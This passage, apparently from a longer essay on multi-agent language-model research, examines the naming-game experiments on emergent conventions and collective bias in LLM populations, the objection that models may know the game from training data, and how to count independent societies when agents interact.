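The naming game allows a direct comparison between one model alone and the same model in a group, which most of the cases so far lack. Players try to say the same word as a partner without discussing it first. Researchers have used the game since the 1990s to study how a community can agree on a name when nobody is in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). *Science Advances* published the paper in 2025, and Barrie and Törnberg's objection about training data was a response to it.

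### How the game works

In the version without language models, each simulated player keeps a list of words that starts empty. A program repeatedly picks two players at random. The first says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the second already has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the second adds it. Many words circulate for a while, but eventually the players settle on one, though the rules favour none of them.

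Flint Ashery and colleagues put 24 agents in each group, all running on the same model. Their program repeatedly picks two agents at random and asks each for a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent sees both players' choices and the points from its own last five encounters, and nothing else about the group. The prompt describes a 100-round game between two players, so the agents have a reason to match their partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group.

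The program reshuffles the list for each agent every time, because agents could otherwise coordinate by picking the first letter, as several of Bin Tareaf's models did. Agents also give their letter before their reason, so that the written reasoning cannot influence the choice.

The experiment used four models from only two families. Three were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

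### How the groups reach agreement

At first, partners seldom match, but then one letter spreads until every agent uses it. Groups built on three of the models had agreed by the fifteenth population round, a unit of time scaled to group size. Groups built on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

In a simpler version of the game with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 kept its letter after 99.4% of successes and switched to its partner's after 97.3% of failures. If agents always followed this rule, an agent playing Q and one playing M would swap letters when they met, so the number of agents on each letter would stay the same and the group would never agree. Agreement therefore depends on agents sometimes breaking the rule because of something earlier in their record.

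### Groups lean where single agents do not

With ten letters, groups settled on some letters much more often than one time in ten, and the favoured letters differed between models. Agents sometimes start with a preference, which could explain this. Offered the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and the groups settled on A. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, single agents on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 still had significant preferences, while those on Claude and Llama 2 did not.

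The two-letter version gives a cleaner comparison. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked each model for its first choice, with an empty record, 10,000 times (5,000 for Llama 3). None of the four models' choices differed significantly from an even split. With that many trials, a leaning of two percentage points would almost certainly have shown up. Yet groups of these models settled on one letter more often than the other.

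To find out why, they measured what a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after each possible short history.

| Choice | Probability of M, averaged over equally likely histories |
|---|---|
| First | 0.508 |
| Second | 0.487 |
| Third | 0.563 |

The leaning appears at the third choice because the model treats mirror-image histories differently, even though the rules don't distinguish the two letters. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

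A group magnifies a leaning of this size. If 24 agents each independently chose M with probability 0.563, and the more common letter won, M would win about 73% of the time. In the real game, the leaning can also affect each later encounter, which gives M a further advantage.

The lone model and the group have the same training, so training cannot explain the difference between them unless the group setting brings out something that the lone model does not show.

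The baseline, however, covers only the first choice. A single agent already leans towards M when it reads a written history of two encounters, whether or not a real partner produced that history. The leaning is therefore partly inherited, but testing an agent with no history does not reveal it, just as one short answer did not reveal where self-conversations would end. Post-training did not create the tendency. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the untuned Llama 3.1 base model, using two random six-character strings that it chose equally often at first, and by the second choice it leaned strongly towards one of them.

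A stricter baseline would be a full-length game between one agent and a scripted partner that picks letters at random. If the lone agent comes to favour M as strongly as the groups do, the preference can develop without a group. If the groups favour M more strongly, the difference measures what interaction between agents adds.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups hold a convention. They filled every agent's record with successful matches on one letter, then introduced a "committed minority" of agents that always played the other letter. In a laboratory experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn an established convention.

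For language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and the letter. One committed agent among 48, or 2%, could overturn a convention among Llama 3 agents, while one Llama 2 convention fell only when 67% of the group opposed it. Overturning the favoured letter took more committed agents than overturning the other. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even with no committed agents.

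Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven of his twelve models, and none of the seven fell within the 21 to 25% range he takes from the experiments with people. Two were at 20% and five at 30% or more. In his groups of 24, only six agents falls within that range, so a model can miss it by a single agent. The wide spread between models is better evidence that they differ from people than the near misses are.

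### The objection that the models know the game

Barrie and Törnberg object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the last word it matched on, which makes later matches more likely by construction. Their more important objection is data leakage, since models trained on accounts of such games may be reproducing a known result.

To check, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to fourteen models, including versions of Llama, Claude, GPT, Gemma and DeepSeek. They asked each model ten times whether the setup resembled a theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked the scores by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge, though many did.

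Barrie and Törnberg doubt that replacing the letters with unusual symbols would disguise the game. They suggest inventing a new game, but it would have to model some human behaviour worth studying. They also point out that people have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

### How well the reply answers it

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule about matched words as a standard part of the naming game. They argue that it treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why groups prefer one letter. They are right, and the rule may not matter much for agreement either, because Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a successful letter when the researchers measured its choices directly.

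Flint Ashery and colleagues then asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. Each model answered "one opponent" all five times. The strategy the models describe for that case is to keep their first successful letter for the rest of the game. If agents did so, different pairs would settle on different letters, and the group would not reach the agreement that the researchers observed. This is good evidence against the claim that the models are simply carrying out a strategy they already know.

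They go too far when they infer from the large populations in most naming game papers that the models are not relying on earlier knowledge. The models' training data also covers two-player games, and GPT-4.1 named the theory of such games when Barrie and Törnberg asked.

The argument from committed minorities is only partly convincing. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that a model following a known script would keep to the winning letter once everyone had agreed on it. But a model following a rule of matching its partners would change letters when they kept playing another one, and it could have learned that rule, as well as the idea of tipping points, from textbooks. The thresholds of 2% and 67% are better evidence against recitation, because they are far from the 25% in the published experiment. Llama 3.1's unprompted change of convention is similar evidence, since a model reciting the literature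 would not be expected to abandon a settled agreement.

They also argue that a model may recognise a game without using what it knows about it, though they admit that this is difficult to test. Bin Tareaf's results support their argument. He asked his models, outside the games, whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not predict how they behaved in it. The evidence is modest because he tested only twelve fairly small models.

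Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage can spoil other experiments. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most models' responses attributed their choices to the existing literature. The researchers chose the naming game partly because it has no right answer that a model could have memorized.

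### Knowing the outcome and knowing the winner

Separating two kinds of knowledge resolves much of the dispute. A model can learn from books that players in such a game tend to agree, but not that they will agree on M rather than Q. Barrie and Törnberg's objection therefore has some force against the finding that groups converge, although groups following the models' own advice would not converge. It has almost no force against the finding that groups favour particular letters.

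But even if the game did not leak into the training data, models can inherit preferences from training that influence which letter wins. A model can prefer A without knowing about conventions, and Bin Tareaf's models settled on the same name after he shuffled the list.

The number of matches between agents can separate the model's leaning from the accidents of each run. Suppose that M wins in 36 of 40 groups. Two agents from the same finished group always match. Two agents from different groups match with probability

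0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

and two lone agents making their first choice match half the time. The increase from 0.5 to 0.82 comes from a tendency that all groups on this model share, which mixes inheritance and amplification. The increase from 0.82 to 1 depends on what happened in a particular group, and it is the part that most clearly requires interaction.

### What a second family adds

Claude groups also converge, so convergence is not peculiar to Llama. But as in the lantern festival example, we can infer little about the cause from this.

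Repeating the comparison between lone agents and groups is more useful. When Claude has no preference at its first choice but its groups do, the lone model serves as a control. If two model families produce the same story or belief, both may have already learned it in training. A replication of the naming game repeats the difference between one agent and many, even if the winning letter changes from one family to the next. Similar training could still have taught both families to respond to interaction histories in the same lopsided way.

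If two families did favour the same letter, that would suggest a shared leaning, but the evidence is very weak when there are only two letters to choose from. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe M as the stronger letter in the minority experiments without distinguishing between models. Even if M was stronger for all four models, four separate coin tosses would all land the same way one time in eight. If the three Llamas count as one source, the chance of agreement rises to one in two. With ten letters, two families would share a favourite by chance only about one time in ten, and there the favourites did vary.

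This case is more informative than the others, partly because it has a solo baseline for each exact model version, based on thousands of trials. Letters carry few associations and random strings even fewer, whereas a lighthouse or a sacred memory has many from existing writing. The outcomes also vary between runs that start in the same way, which makes it possible to compare different histories. Crustafarianism arose only once, and Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself nearly all went the same way, so neither allows that comparison.

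The disadvantage is that the method uses letters, which are unlike myths and other cultural products. To test something closer to culture, an experimenter could find ten village festivals that a model proposes equally often when alone, let groups choose among them, and repeat the experiment forty times. If the groups usually chose the lantern festival, she could then test whether a single agent with an equally long history did the same.

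### Counting societies instead of agents

Forty groups of 24 agents provide only 40 observations of which letter wins, not 960, because the agents in a group all use the same letter once they have agreed. If agents replace families in the formula for the effective number of replications, a correlation of 1 reduces 24 agents to one.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how far this applies to less obvious outcomes. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model identical instructions, except for a private brief that gave half the agents one view of a budget problem and the other half a different view. In each of 30 rounds, agents talked in pairs, only within their own half, about how to divide a community grant or, in a separate scenario, a company's AI adoption fund. Before and after, each agent answered a ten-question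 personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget, and the team added up how far its scores moved on five traits.

In the community grant scenario, scores moved by an average of 1.68 points after the conversations, and by 0.76 points for agents that read a brief but talked to nobody. In the company scenario, the averages were 1.63 and 0.71. The difference in both scenarios is about 0.9 points, which is less than a fifth of a point per trait on a five-point scale.

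Zheng and colleagues also included a solo baseline matched for the amount of writing, in which agents made the same number of model calls but used them to reason privately about the budget. Their scores moved by 1.45 and 1.43. Writing alone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the extra movement, and the remaining difference between social and solo agents was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that long histories change agents' answers, but the title's claim about social interaction is stronger than this comparison supports.

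The measured inflation of the sample was also small. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much more alike agents in the same run were than agents from different runs, then applied the same formula.

| Scenario and condition | Correlation within a run | Agents | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community grant, with conversation | −0.079 | 64 | 64 |
| Community grant, brief only | 0.129 | 40 | 21 |
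| Company fund, with conversation | 0.034 | 64 | 51.6 |
| Company fund, brief only | 0.043 | 40 | 30.8 |

They report that counting agents can overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, a figure that comes from agents that never interacted. Among agents that did interact, the factor was 1.00 in one scenario and 1.24 in the other. All these estimates are rough because each condition had only five or eight runs.

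The run, meaning one whole society, is still the right unit to count, because the dependence between agents varies with the outcome measured. The change in an agent's personality scores may be almost unrelated to its neighbours' scores, while the letter it uses in a finished naming game is completely determined by its neighbours' letters. Researchers seldom know in advance which case they have, and counting runs is safe in both. The choice of unit can change the conclusion. In the company scenario, Zheng and colleagues compared agents that had briefs and conversations with agents that had neither. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.002 when they counted agents and 0.055 when they counted runs.

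The agents' vocabulary showed clearer signs of interaction than their questionnaire answers did. Agents that talked to one another came to share more vocabulary with their own half than with the other half, and this gap grew between the fifth and thirtieth rounds. Among the solo agents, the gap stayed level or shrank. One agent came to call its proposed spending on employee support a "Human Readiness Shield", in line with its group's consensus. A phrase like that is closer to a cultural item than a personality score is, and an experimenter could check how often solo agents invent it.

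Many societies run on one model are still a narrow sample, as were the 200 conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison between conversation and the brief alone on other models. Conversation moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores 1.6 and 1.3 points more than the brief alone did in the two scenarios, while for GPT-4.1-mini the differences were 0.1 points and almost nothing.
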